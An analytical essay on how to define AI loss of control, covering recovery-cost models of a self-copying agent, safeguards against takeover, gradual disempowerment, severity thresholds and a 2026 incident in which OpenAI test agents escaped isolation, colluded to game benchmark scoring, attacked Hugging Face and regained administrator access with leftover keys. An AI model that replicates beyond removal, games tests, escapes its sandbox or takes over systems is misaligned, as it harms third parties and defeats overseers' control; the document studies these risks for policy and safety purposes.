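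Martin also compares two ways of counting costs. Under the first, farmers accept lower profits but never a loss, so any plan that causes even a brief loss has infinite cost. Under the second, they accept temporary losses, and the total cost includes both those losses and the time the lake stays murky. The second rule allows every plan the first allows, plus some harsher ones that clear the lake sooner. The same lake can therefore be unrecoverable under the first rule but recoverable at high cost under the second. Likewise, whether someone calls an AI incident impossible to recover from may depend on which responses they have ruled out.

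The analogy has limits. Martin leaves out what the managing institution spends on its own measures and assumes that it can afford them. Much of the disagreement about AI incidents concerns that spending, so *R* includes it. Her method is also practical only for problems with few variables and ignores uncertainty about the model's parameters, according to *Lake eutrophication*, a later paper that adopts her framework. *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* replaces the cost with the highest achievable probability of reaching a safe state by the deadline. That is closer to what officials would face in case B, where nobody could prove that a shutdown would reach every copy.

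### Copying against removal

An invented example shows how quickly an incident can move from cheap to impossible. Suppose that an agent starts with 100 copies and doubles them every day, and that responders can remove at most 500 copies a day. If *N* is the number of copies, *r* the growth rate and *k* the number removed each day, then:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN* − *k*

If the number of copies, *N*, doubles daily, its growth rate *r* is 0.693 per day. *N* falls only if *rN* is less than *k*, the number of copies responders can delete per day, so *N* must be below *k*/*r*, or about 721. Above that limit, the agent makes copies faster than responders can delete them. If responders delete nothing, *N* passes the limit after about 2.85 days.

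If responders start removing copies on day 2, there are 400, and they eliminate them all in about 1.2 days. If they start on day 4, the same agent has 1,600 copies and is adding about 1,100 a day. Responders remove 500 a day, so they would fail even if they continued for a year.

Responders on day 4 can still regain control if they first stop the copying, for example by shutting down the networks the agent uses. Removing all 1,600 copies would then take 3.2 days. In principle, they could reopen the networks after about 1.8 days, when fewer than 721 copies remain, and remove the rest even as the agent resumes copying itself.

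Suppose that removal costs $1 million a day and a shutdown costs $1 billion a day. The recovery cost is about $1.2 million on day 2 and about $1.8 billion on day 4. If a shutdown is unavailable, because nobody has the authority to order one or the equipment to carry it out, the cost on day 4 is infinite. Whether recovery is "extremely costly" or "impossible" then depends entirely on whether somebody decided to provide that authority and equipment before the incident began.

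The cheapest plan also depends on an accurate count. If responders reopen the networks when they believe 700 copies remain but the true number is 730, the agent will again make copies faster than they can remove them. Cautious officials would keep the networks closed for longer, so the actual cost will usually exceed *R*.

Each doubling of removal capacity gives responders only one more doubling time before the agent reaches the limit. If they could remove 1,000 copies a day instead of 500, the limit would double to about 1,443, but the agent would reach it only one day later. Slowing the agent's growth both raises the limit and delays the agent in reaching it. On day 4, responders who can remove 500 copies a day would succeed without a complete shutdown if they could lengthen the doubling time from one day to a little over 2.2 days.

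The result in this example depends heavily on the fixed removal rate, which suits a team of technicians who clean machines by hand. An automatic update that reached every infected machine with the same probability each day would remove copies in proportion to their number. If it removed them faster than they multiplied, it would succeed however late it started, so delay would make recovery harder but never impossible. WannaCry was an even more favourable case, because its spread largely stopped once its web address responded. But an adversarial agent might adapt by copying itself faster or interfering with removal, and the last few copies would probably be the hardest to find. The figure of 721 applies only to this example, but wherever responders have limited capacity and the system can spread, a long enough delay may make recovery impossible.

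Nobody can tell whether an AI system is recoverable by examining the system alone. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* similarly concludes from research on global catastrophes that managing the risk requires attention to the setting in which people use the AI system and to their ability to intervene.

### Can preparation make the impossible merely costly?

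Gruetzemacher's boldest claim is that resilience, meaning preparation that hardens infrastructure and institutions, can make regaining control extremely costly where it would otherwise be impossible. One kind of preparation keeps containment possible however capable the AI system becomes. His examples are robots whose hardware stops working without regular authorisation from people, and power stations with physical shutdown controls that no software can override. The other kind reduces the harm of containment itself, for instance through reserves of food and medicine that would last through a long shutdown. In the notation above, the first adds a response to *P* where there would have been none, and the second lowers *d*(*u*).

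The second kind also makes officials more willing to act. A government that expects a power cut to starve its cities will hesitate to order one, and an adversarial AI system could take that hesitation into account. Gruetzemacher therefore expects resilience to help deter a takeover, since a system considering one would be less certain of success. This assumes that the system weighs its chances of success and finds the threat credible.

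The claim is logically sound. In the example of the copying agent, the day-4 incident would be recoverable without any shutdown if the removal capacity were 1,110 copies a day instead of 500. It would also be recoverable at the original capacity with a prepared shutdown. But there is little empirical evidence on whether real safeguards would hold against a much more capable adversary.

Gruetzemacher relies on *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, in which the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that physics, information theory and the difficulty of certain computations would limit even a superintelligent system, and that engineers can build security on those limits. In their hypothetical case, an AI adversary tries to intercept a message between two people. As the adversary becomes more capable, the defenders add layers of protection, ending with a cipher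 whose key is truly random. Each layer takes the adversary more time or resources to overcome and makes detection more likely. But Vermeer and Heitzenrater present the idea that such safeguards would be useful as a hypothesis for others to test, and they don't claim that any defence would be perfect. Delay and detection help if responders can use the time, and the copying example shows how much a day or two can matter.

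*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND researchers' work, raises several objections. People have already defeated some of these safeguards, including the physical separation of computers from the internet, so a superintelligent system presumably could too. Repeated security reviews might take years, which is too slow if AI advances quickly. Leading decision-makers would also have to support the effort, and many don't yet take the danger seriously. According to the commentary, requiring several people to approve a dangerous action is more promising, since an AI system would have to persuade all of them, but it probably doesn't make the AI's success as unlikely as the RAND researchers suggest.

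Past breaches show only that some versions of a safeguard are badly built or badly used, so they are a weaker objection than they seem. Vermeer and Heitzenrater also want to combine layers of safeguards so that one failure isn't fatal. But the breaches do put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a superintelligent adversary cannot do something, and that claim needs better support than a record of defences that ordinary attackers have breached.

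It is also difficult to make recovery possible where it would otherwise be impossible. Gruetzemacher proposes that experts list every assumption that must hold for recovery to remain possible, and then secure each one. Hardening the power grid makes one route to an unrecoverable outcome harder, but a capable adversary would look for another. Security engineers can therefore make recovery possible, though costly, in particular scenarios long before they can do so against an adversary that chooses among scenarios. Gruetzemacher concedes that the list would need continual revision and that it is unclear which organisation could manage it.

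Evidence about present capabilities is discouraging. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three measures against a system that had spread worldwide: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would hunt or crowd out the rogue system. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable and that the first two would severely damage society. Many players in RAND's exercise similarly thought that an effective response to agents that had spread so widely might be "nearly impossible", and they stressed the need to build capabilities beforehand. Their opinions are weak evidence of what is technically feasible, because they spent only two hours responding to a deliberately severe scenario.

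Vermeer's conclusion also covers only measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice. He set aside local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of the paper, relies mainly on local measures and on preparation before an incident. The two positions are compatible, because a worldwide outbreak of a highly capable system may well be unrecoverable with today's tools, while better preparation could change that for some systems and some stages of an outbreak. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, an overview of its research on the subject, reports a common finding that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives.

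If the claim is even partly right, it creates a problem for narrow definitions, because two countries could suffer identical incidents and only the one that had neglected its power grid would count as having lost control. Better preparation would also mean that fewer events counted as loss of control, even though the AI system was no more obedient. Under the 2026 wording, both countries have lost control if recovery is extremely costly even for the better prepared one.

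### Who is able to regain control

The recovery cost also depends on who is responding. In case B, the agent's operator cannot delete copies on machines that belong to other people, so for the operator alone the cost is infinite. A government can order a shutdown within its borders, but copies abroad would return as soon as it reconnected. A group of governments can do everything that its members can do separately, and more besides, so the recovery cost for the group can never exceed the cost for any one of them. (This holds if the cost includes damage to everyone, whoever suffers it.)

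Gruetzemacher accepts that no single nation could manage a major incident of this kind without either getting other nations' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. He lists his neglect of international coordination among the framework's most significant limitations. A response that requires many governments to act at once may therefore be technically possible, in that some combination of human actions would restore control, but politically impossible, because the people needed to carry it out would not agree to it or would not act in time.

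Unanimous agreement can be unlikely even when each government will probably join. If a shutdown needs 20 governments and each has a 90% chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 join is only about 12%. Real governments influence each other, which could make the odds better or worse.

In the hardest case, no AI system resists. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how many small improvements in AI could gradually reduce people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. These institutions serve human interests partly because they need people to take part. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and losing influence in one area makes it easier to lose in others. For example, an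 economy that needs little human labour gives its owners more power over politics and the media. Chin and colleagues quote a description of the resulting condition, in which humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

Throughout this process, people could physically switch the machines off. But a company that gave up AI alone would lose business to its competitors, and a country that did so might fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Each may prefer that everyone give up AI, and still be right not to go first. Kulveit and colleagues call the overall result "effectively irreversible", which doesn't require any individual step to be irreversible.

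On Chin and colleagues' account of control, a working off switch may not be enough. They treat a group's inability to come together and choose goals as a complete failure of goal-setting. On that view, humanity could have every technical means of recovery and still not be in control, because no body could decide to use them. Gruetzemacher similarly counts the inability to decide collectively on a shutdown as a form of accidental loss of control, but he classes such scenarios as extremely costly, rather than impossible, to recover from.

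One argument for his classification is that something politically impossible can suddenly become possible. In early 2020, dozens of governments closed schools, borders and businesses within weeks, which few people would have thought possible a year before. A frightening AI incident might produce agreement just as quickly, but it would not let responders remove copies of the AI faster than their equipment allows.

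In gradual disempowerment, however, delay tends to weaken people's means of reaching agreement. Votes and strikes have less influence over a state that no longer depends on its citizens' work. The society may also resemble Martin's hysteretic lake. If people have lost the skills to run a hospital or a power grid, cutting AI use to the level at which the trouble began would not restore their independence. They would have to cut it further and relearn those skills first. Delay therefore makes recovery harder and leaves fewer people able to organise it.

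Definitions of loss of control need to specify who would have to be able to regain it. If "impossible" means that no combination of human actions would work, gradual disempowerment remains recoverable for as long as people could physically disconnect the machines. If it means that no existing person or group, and no coalition that could realistically form, could carry out those actions, a disempowered society may have lost control permanently even while disconnection remains physically possible. The second reading fits the phrase "outside of anyone's control" better, since a coalition that will never form cannot control anything. But it requires predicting which coalitions could form, and that prediction is likely to be less reliable than an engineer's estimate of how many copies of an AI system a team can delete in a day.

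## Where thresholds of severity and persistence put the boundary

Besides a condition about recovery, a definition of loss of control can require that an event harm a minimum number of people, or that the system resist attempts to stop it for a minimum time. Stix and colleagues tried to quantify these conditions but turned to scenarios researchers have written about AI systems escaping control, because existing definitions disagreed too much to provide a figure.

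### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

They collected 130 works from academics, think tanks and government agencies, then applied three filters. The first kept only passages that explain in detail how an outcome comes about. Some tell a story, such as one in which American power companies hand the electricity grid to AI systems that turn out to pursue the wrong target. Others make an argument, such as the philosopher Leonard Dung's five-premise case that AI is likely to disempower humanity within this century.

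With the second filter, they kept the forty scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions. These came from the European code of practice, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, the 2025 *Singapore Consensus* and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the United States Senate. They could not rely on searching for the phrase "loss of control", because most of the works never use it. The test was generous, since the bill covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would admit something as minor as case A, the deleted database.

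The third filter removed scenarios whose outcomes were too vague to price, which left 12. Stix and colleagues chose money as their measure because events that affect more people, or affect them more severely, usually cost more, and because economists have already estimated the cost of many kinds of disaster. They found existing estimates for events similar to six of the scenarios and made rough calculations for the other six.

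In the electricity scenario, for example, they assumed that 5% to 15% of demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months, a shortfall of 82 to 246 million megawatt-hours. At $10,000 to $15,000 of lost value per megawatt-hour, the damage would be about $0.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion, and they used the midpoint. For human extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and an estimate of $600 trillion by the American judge Richard Posner, who valued each life at $50,000.

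### Two thresholds on a logarithmic scale

Stix and colleagues converted each price into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

On this logarithmic scale, a loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100, so each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. A loss of $1.4 billion scores 62, $30 billion about 71, and $1 trillion about 81.

Stix and colleagues then drew two thresholds. The lower one comes from the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011), in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies listed the kinds of event that could matter to the whole country and set a minimum size for each. An earthquake, a flood or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure qualified if it caused direct losses of more than $100 million. For a cyberattack on data, the minimum was $1 billion. A working draft of the next edition, *Strategic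 National Risk Assessment* (2015), keeps that figure and applies it to events that seriously compromise the integrity or availability of data. Stix and colleagues took the $1 billion figure, the highest economic threshold, and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion.

The upper threshold is existential catastrophe, in Ord's sense. No figure for it was found in the literature, so the line is placed at the top of the scale for illustration. Events below the lower threshold are deviations, those between the two thresholds are bounded loss of control, and those at the top are strict loss of control.

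| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself illicitly and steals billions from financial systems | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An email assistant gradually makes its users anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI systems that run power grids cause long blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| Military AI sets off skirmishes between China and its rivals | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
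| A security system locks people out of critical infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| An AI system helps terrorists to release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| People shut down an economy of automated companies | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

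Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, four are strict, and none is a deviation. The bounded scenarios cost from $1.4 billion to $550 trillion, a roughly 390,000-fold range. The cheapest is a theft that a large bank could survive, and the most expensive is a pandemic that kills 25% to 35% of humanity. A government would need very different plans for the two. Stix and colleagues expect later research to divide the bounded category further. In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the study, they describe the taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp".

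In the security scenario, an AI system that defends computer networks starts treating human delay as a risk and revokes the access of the people who administer hospitals, ports and banks. It has embedded itself in firmware and backups, so it is hard to remove. People eventually take the affected systems offline, and recovery is slow. Stix and colleagues judge that this scenario fits the 2025 wording, "no clear path to regaining control", even though people do regain control in the end.

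### One price for two axes

The graph has separate axes for severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues plotted each scenario's cost on both. They explain that scenarios in the literature seldom include details about persistence, and that they believe the two measures are nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios. To support this, they cite evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises cost more than shorter ones.

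That evidence shows that duration raises cost, but not that we can infer duration from cost. An event that does *h* dollars of harm a day for *t* days costs *h* × *t*, so a cost of $30 billion could come from a single day of harm or from $100 million a day for 300 days. Because the graph infers persistence from cost, every scenario on it lies on the diagonal. None can appear in the corners, where severity is high and persistence low or the reverse. A separate persistence threshold would make a difference only in those corners, so the graph can support only a cost threshold.

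The email assistant scenario, by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, shows a problem with using severity to set the boundary. In it, a popular writing tool makes people more anxious and easier to offend, and it takes years for everyone to notice the pattern. Stix and colleagues assumed that another 1% of American adults would develop an anxiety disorder, at a medical cost of $2,305 each per year, for a total of $6.32 billion. That cost puts the scenario in the category of bounded loss of control, which is for events that are difficult to contain. But the company could withdraw the tool on the day it learned of the problem. Although the harm is hard to detect, and detection is part of regaining control, nothing about the tool makes it hard to stop.

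Critch and Russell's scenario about automated companies has the opposite problem. People can stop the companies only by agreeing on a shutdown that brings decades of economic dislocation. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost at 15% of one year's world output, by analogy with the first three years of the Great Depression, and they concede that this is extremely conservative. If output stayed 15% lower for 20 years, the loss would be about $334 trillion. After 33 years it would pass $550 trillion. Because a measure of cost alone cannot distinguish a very long event from a permanent one, the scenario would then score as high as extinction, even though most people might have survived and the economy might be about to recover.

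Uuk and colleagues nevertheless treat the two axes as independent. They describe a deviation as low in both severity and persistence, bounded loss of control as high in severity but low in persistence, and strict loss of control as high in both. The graph does not support this reading, because it contains no event with high severity and low persistence. The reading also fits the wording poorly, because an event that is "difficult, but possible, to contain" has more than low persistence, as does case B, with its weeks of network shutdowns.

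Persistence needs to be measured separately from severity. One possible measure is how much money and effort recovery takes, which can be very little even when the damage is large, as in the WannaCry outbreak.

### What imagined scenarios can show

The filter for concreteness favours extinction. Extinction costs the same however it comes about, so the cost of any scenario that ends in it is easy to estimate, whereas there is no obvious way to put a figure on a gradual loss of political influence. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this may cause a slight distortion, and suggest that later research might estimate the cost of whatever happens immediately before extinction instead. The proportions among the 12 scenarios are therefore a poor guide to the proportions among all 40. If extinction is overrepresented, bounded events may dominate the literature even more than they appear to. But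 the 28 discarded scenarios could also include many slow losses of influence, and it is not obvious which degree those belong to.

The sample is also less varied than it looks, because the 12 scenarios come from eight works, and two of those works supply half of them. One of the extinction scenarios and the costly shutdown are the worst and best endings of the same story by Critch and Russell about automated companies. Stix and colleagues conclude that scholarly discussion focuses on bounded loss of control. That conclusion is plausible but rests on a small number of writers.

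They defend the lower threshold, $1.4 billion, by pointing out that no priced scenario falls below it. From this they infer that "loss of control" does not cover smaller events, and so did not cover anything AI systems had done by November 2025. A footnote puts the cheapest scenario at $30 billion, 21 times the threshold, but their appendix prices the theft at $3 billion, only about twice the threshold, and the email assistant at $6.32 billion. The threshold comes from a list of national risks, not from the scenarios, which fit any other figure up to $3 billion just as well. The $100 million threshold for physical infrastructure, for example, would have classified all 12 the same way.

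People who write detailed scenarios about advanced AI mostly want to warn of disasters, so they have little reason to describe a deleted database. The absence of such small mishaps from their scenarios doesn't show that "loss of control" excludes them. Usage is still some evidence of what a term means, and this evidence is a little stronger because small mishaps would have passed the second filter if anyone had described them in enough detail. But usage can't show where the boundary ought to lie, because that depends on what officials and companies need the term for.

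In reply, Stix and colleagues defend a threshold without relying on the literature. The European code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and it describes such risks as having a significant impact on the European market and being able to spread at scale. A single deleted database has no such impact, so they doubt that the code's drafters meant to include one, even if a literal reading suggests otherwise. They apply the same reasoning to OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something without permission after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. They argue that counting such events would make the term too broad to be useful and would invite false alarms. This is a good argument for having some threshold, but it doesn't favour $1.4 billion over a figure ten times higher or lower.

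A threshold in dollars also depends on the value assigned to a life. DHS measured some kinds of event by deaths, injuries or illnesses because these seemed more appropriate than money, but Stix and colleagues used only the economic thresholds. For mass deaths they followed Posner in valuing a life at $50,000, so the $1.4 billion threshold corresponds to 28,000 deaths. An AI system that killed 20,000 people and did no other damage would then count only as a deviation, which few people would accept. American regulators generally value a life at more than $10 million. At $10 million the threshold falls to 140 deaths, but the lethal virus then costs over $20,000 trillion and scores far above their figure for extinction.

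They accept that money may not be the perfect measure, and suggest two alternatives, which are rating the damage to each affected person's health on a scale from 0 to 1 or measuring lost wellbeing. Either would remove the problem of pricing lives, but would not measure persistence.

### Combinations that fit none of the three degrees

Suppose that an AI system at a chemical plant releases a toxic cloud that kills thousands of people within an hour. An operator immediately switches the system off, and the cloud disperses by evening. The event is far too severe to be a deviation. A bounded event should be difficult to contain, and this one isn't, but the harm it causes would put it in the bounded category anyway. Uuk and colleagues' reading, which combines high severity with low persistence, fits this event exactly but doesn't fit case B. Officials would respond to the toxic cloud with ambulances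 and an investigation, whereas in case B governments would have to decide which networks to shut down and for how long.

Case C, the harmless program, has the reverse combination. The scoring formula cannot handle it because its harm is zero, and zero has no logarithm. If it counts as a deviation, nobody can contain it. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* offers a way to give it some weight by including loss of control itself among the harms, alongside financial loss and loss of life. On that view, case C harms people even though it causes no other harm, but nobody knows how much.

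Small permanent costs are also hard to classify. If the program wasted $10 million of electricity a year, its total cost would pass $1.4 billion after 140 years, so its category would depend on how many years were counted. Economists usually give less weight to later costs. If they discounted future costs by 3% a year, an endless annual loss of $10 million would be equivalent to losing about $333 million today ($10 million divided by 0.03), and the program would always remain a deviation.

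Case D involves permanent loss of control without extinction, and whether it fits the strict category depends on which of Stix and colleagues' two wordings is used. Their main text gives extinction as an example of a maximally severe and permanent event, so a permanent takeover can qualify even if people survive it. Their executive summary limits the category to events in which humanity becomes extinct. That excludes the takeover, which doesn't belong in the bounded category either because nobody can contain it.

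Their treatment of the literature doesn't settle the matter. They exclude human disempowerment from their scope because its nature is too uncertain. Yet one of their four extinction scenarios comes from Dung and covers any condition in which humanity permanently loses the ability to determine its own future. They assign it the economic cost of extinction because Dung considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment. Other forms would be hard to capture with an economic measure. If AI systems took over every institution and managed the economy well, output might rise, and case D would have no measured cost.

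Stix and colleagues chose existential catastrophe as their upper threshold, and that broader idea fits this case better than the price they put on it. People who have permanently lost any say over their future have arguably lost humanity's long-term potential, however comfortable they are. It therefore makes more sense to treat case D as strict loss of control and extinction as one example of that category.

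A single event can also change category as it unfolds. Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as a potentially "creeping problem", with no identifiable moment at which control was lost, and they accept that some contained deviations may be early signs of worse to come. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* similarly contrasts a quick, overt takeover with an accumulation of small weaknesses that ends in a sudden loss. A label based on final cost, like a requirement of permanence, is of little use in the early stages of either kind of event.

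### Warning levels instead of prices

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of IST built a scale for those early stages, modelled on Britain's terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases. The scale has five levels above a baseline of zero and depends on seven warning signs in the behaviour of AI systems: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a mistaken goal learned in training, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour.

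| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0: baseline | No warning signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1: low | Warning signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2: medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3: high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more signs in the same system |
| 4: severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
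| 5: emergency | Control and containment fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

*Signals in the Noise* presents these levels and the three degrees as similar ways of grading severity, but they are only partly alike. The lower levels depend on where researchers have seen the warning signs and how often, and harm is not a criterion until Level 4. A threat level usually describes a general state of affairs, so a country's terrorism level can be "severe" on a day without an attack. The three degrees classify particular events by their outcomes. A rise from Level 1 to Level 3 means that loss of control has become more likely, not that a small one has occurred.

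In their introduction, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control partly by the operator's inability to return the system to a previous safe state. Their scale also includes a line above which loss of control has gone "beyond reversible intervention", which they explain to mean that people cannot restore systems to a safe state without destructive measures. Case B fits that description because the governments restore control only by shutting down networks. The line therefore marks where recovery starts to require destructive measures, rather than where it becomes impossible. Even their summary of Level 5 refers to "limited containment options", which implies that some options remain.

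Case A is an isolated incident in real use and belongs at Level 2 on the scale. It caused measurable harm, but if that alone were enough for Level 4, almost any faulty program would qualify. The scale is more useful than the three degrees for case C, a persistent system that could reach Level 4 before doing any damage, because an alternative criterion for that level covers systems that operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms. The scale is less useful for cases B and D, because it places both at Level 5, at least while the first attempts to remove the self-copying agent are failing. The three degrees separate those two cases clearly.

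This drawback is reasonable in a warning system, since officials have to use it before they know how an incident will end. But a description written afterwards needs to distinguish weeks of shutdowns from a permanent takeover. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on which level the world had reached by February 2026, and they warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale.

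### Moving the thresholds

To show the effect of each threshold, suppose that the deleted database costs $5 million, the self-copying agent $30 billion and the harmless program nothing. Case D is a permanent takeover that people survive but that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The table below starts from Stix and colleagues' thresholds and changes one condition at a time. "Deviation" here means any event that does not qualify as loss of control.

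Case B qualifies under most of the settings. Excluding it would require raising the severity threshold more than twentyfold or adding a persistence threshold of much more than a few weeks of resistance. This assumes that damage from the network shutdowns counts towards severity, as it does when Stix and colleagues estimate the cost of shutting down the automated companies. If only harm done by the agent counted, case B could fall below $1.4 billion, and whether it qualified would depend only on persistence.

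Case C qualifies only if there is no severity threshold or if permanence alone is enough. Case A qualifies only if the severity threshold is low enough that ordinary software failures often meet it. Case D always qualifies, but if the strict category requires extinction, it falls into a category meant for events that people can contain.

| Thresholds | A: deleted database | B: self-copying agent | C: harmless program | D: takeover |
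|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Stix and colleagues set them | Deviation | Bounded | Deviation | Strict |
| Severity lowered to $1 million | Bounded | Bounded | Deviation | Strict |
| Severity raised to $1 trillion | Deviation | Deviation | Deviation | Strict |
| Persistence of at least a week also required | Deviation | Bounded | Deviation | Strict |
| Permanence also required | Deviation | Deviation | Deviation | Strict |
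| Persistence of at least a week required, with no severity threshold | Deviation | Bounded | Bounded | Strict |
| Strict category lowered to any permanent loss of control | Deviation | Bounded | Strict | Strict |
| Strict category raised to extinction only | Deviation | Bounded | Deviation | Bounded |

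## Whether the incidents of 2026 count as loss of control

Unlike the four invented cases, real incidents seldom come with stated costs and durations, and the companies that have those figures are usually the ones whose systems misbehaved. The best-documented incident of 2026 took place in July, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers.

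### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit specified software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, so some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another while looking for ways to cheat.

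The agents found weaknesses in an internal software service and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI let three outside researchers from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research study the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. The researchers think the agents mainly wanted clues about how the scoring worked.

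Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

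The attack wound down before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. SecurityBrief UK reported that the company's own monitoring had flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes removing the intruder's foothold, rebuilding the compromised machines and replacing credentials. The company still didn't know at that point whose model had attacked it.

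OpenAI's alert on 19 July was instead about agents in later test runs that were taking over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets. Some of these agents ran on a different model and had regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left behind. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked for them to be revoked. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

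OpenAI then deleted 22 administrator accounts agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and began rebuilding the compromised machines. It reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, but later found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet without permission (26 May) to the alert of 19 July | 54 days |
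| Agents reach it again after a repair (8 July) to the same alert | 11.5 days |
| First theft of Hugging Face's data (11 July) to the last recorded action there (13 July) | 2.4 days |
| Alert to the first stopped test runs | 5.5 hours |
| Alert to the shutdown of the last known version | 10 days |

The evidence for these events is uneven. Wijk and colleagues examined mainly the week from 7 to 13 July, relied heavily on AI agents to read transcripts that were too long for people to read, and let OpenAI remove non-public information before publication. Their investigation did not cover the takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure, so the description of that event relies on OpenAI's account.

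### Late detection and difficult recovery

Nearly all the lost time in the table comes before the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the agents and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the software service, OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight on 8 July.

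At each of these points, OpenAI had the means to stop the agents but didn't realise that it should. Similarly, a driver asleep at the wheel has, in ordinary speech, lost control of the car, even though the brakes work and he only has to wake up. Definitions that describe control as an ability leave it unclear whether someone still has that ability when they don't know they need to use it. Definitions with a recovery condition clearly exclude these incidents, because OpenAI could have regained control quickly at any time.

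Delay did make recovery harder. The repair of 5 and 6 July involved a single service and took hours, while after 19 July OpenAI had to rebuild a whole cluster of machines along with its database and storage. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of delay, because the first repair was quick partly because it was incomplete. It erased the agents' messages and closed some of the routes they had used, but it did not remove a model that had learned during training to look for such routes. Agents running on that model devised a new way to exchange messages within two days.

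OpenAI estimates that the monitoring of models' written reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. The company is judging its own remedy with hindsight. Ritika Verma argues more generally in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

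The model's learned habits, the key material that other agents reused, and the files that agents had placed on outside services all outlasted the attack, but OpenAI describes no case in which agents copied the model itself to machines outside OpenAI's control. The agents could send commands through other people's computers, but the model that generated those commands ran on OpenAI's computers, so stopping the test runs stopped the agents. This is the main difference between the July attack and case B, in which the copies survive whatever the operator does on its own machines.

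Neither company has published a cost. The only sum on record is the roughly $400,000 in free computing credits that Wijk and colleagues used for investigation rather than recovery. The largest expense may have been the research model, which OpenAI locked away after stopping all training on it and on models derived from it. The response alone would have had to cost an average of more than $140 million a day, over the ten days between the alert and the last shutdown, to pass Stix and colleagues' threshold of $1.4 billion. That seems unlikely, though nobody outside the companies can check.

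### How the definitions classify the attack

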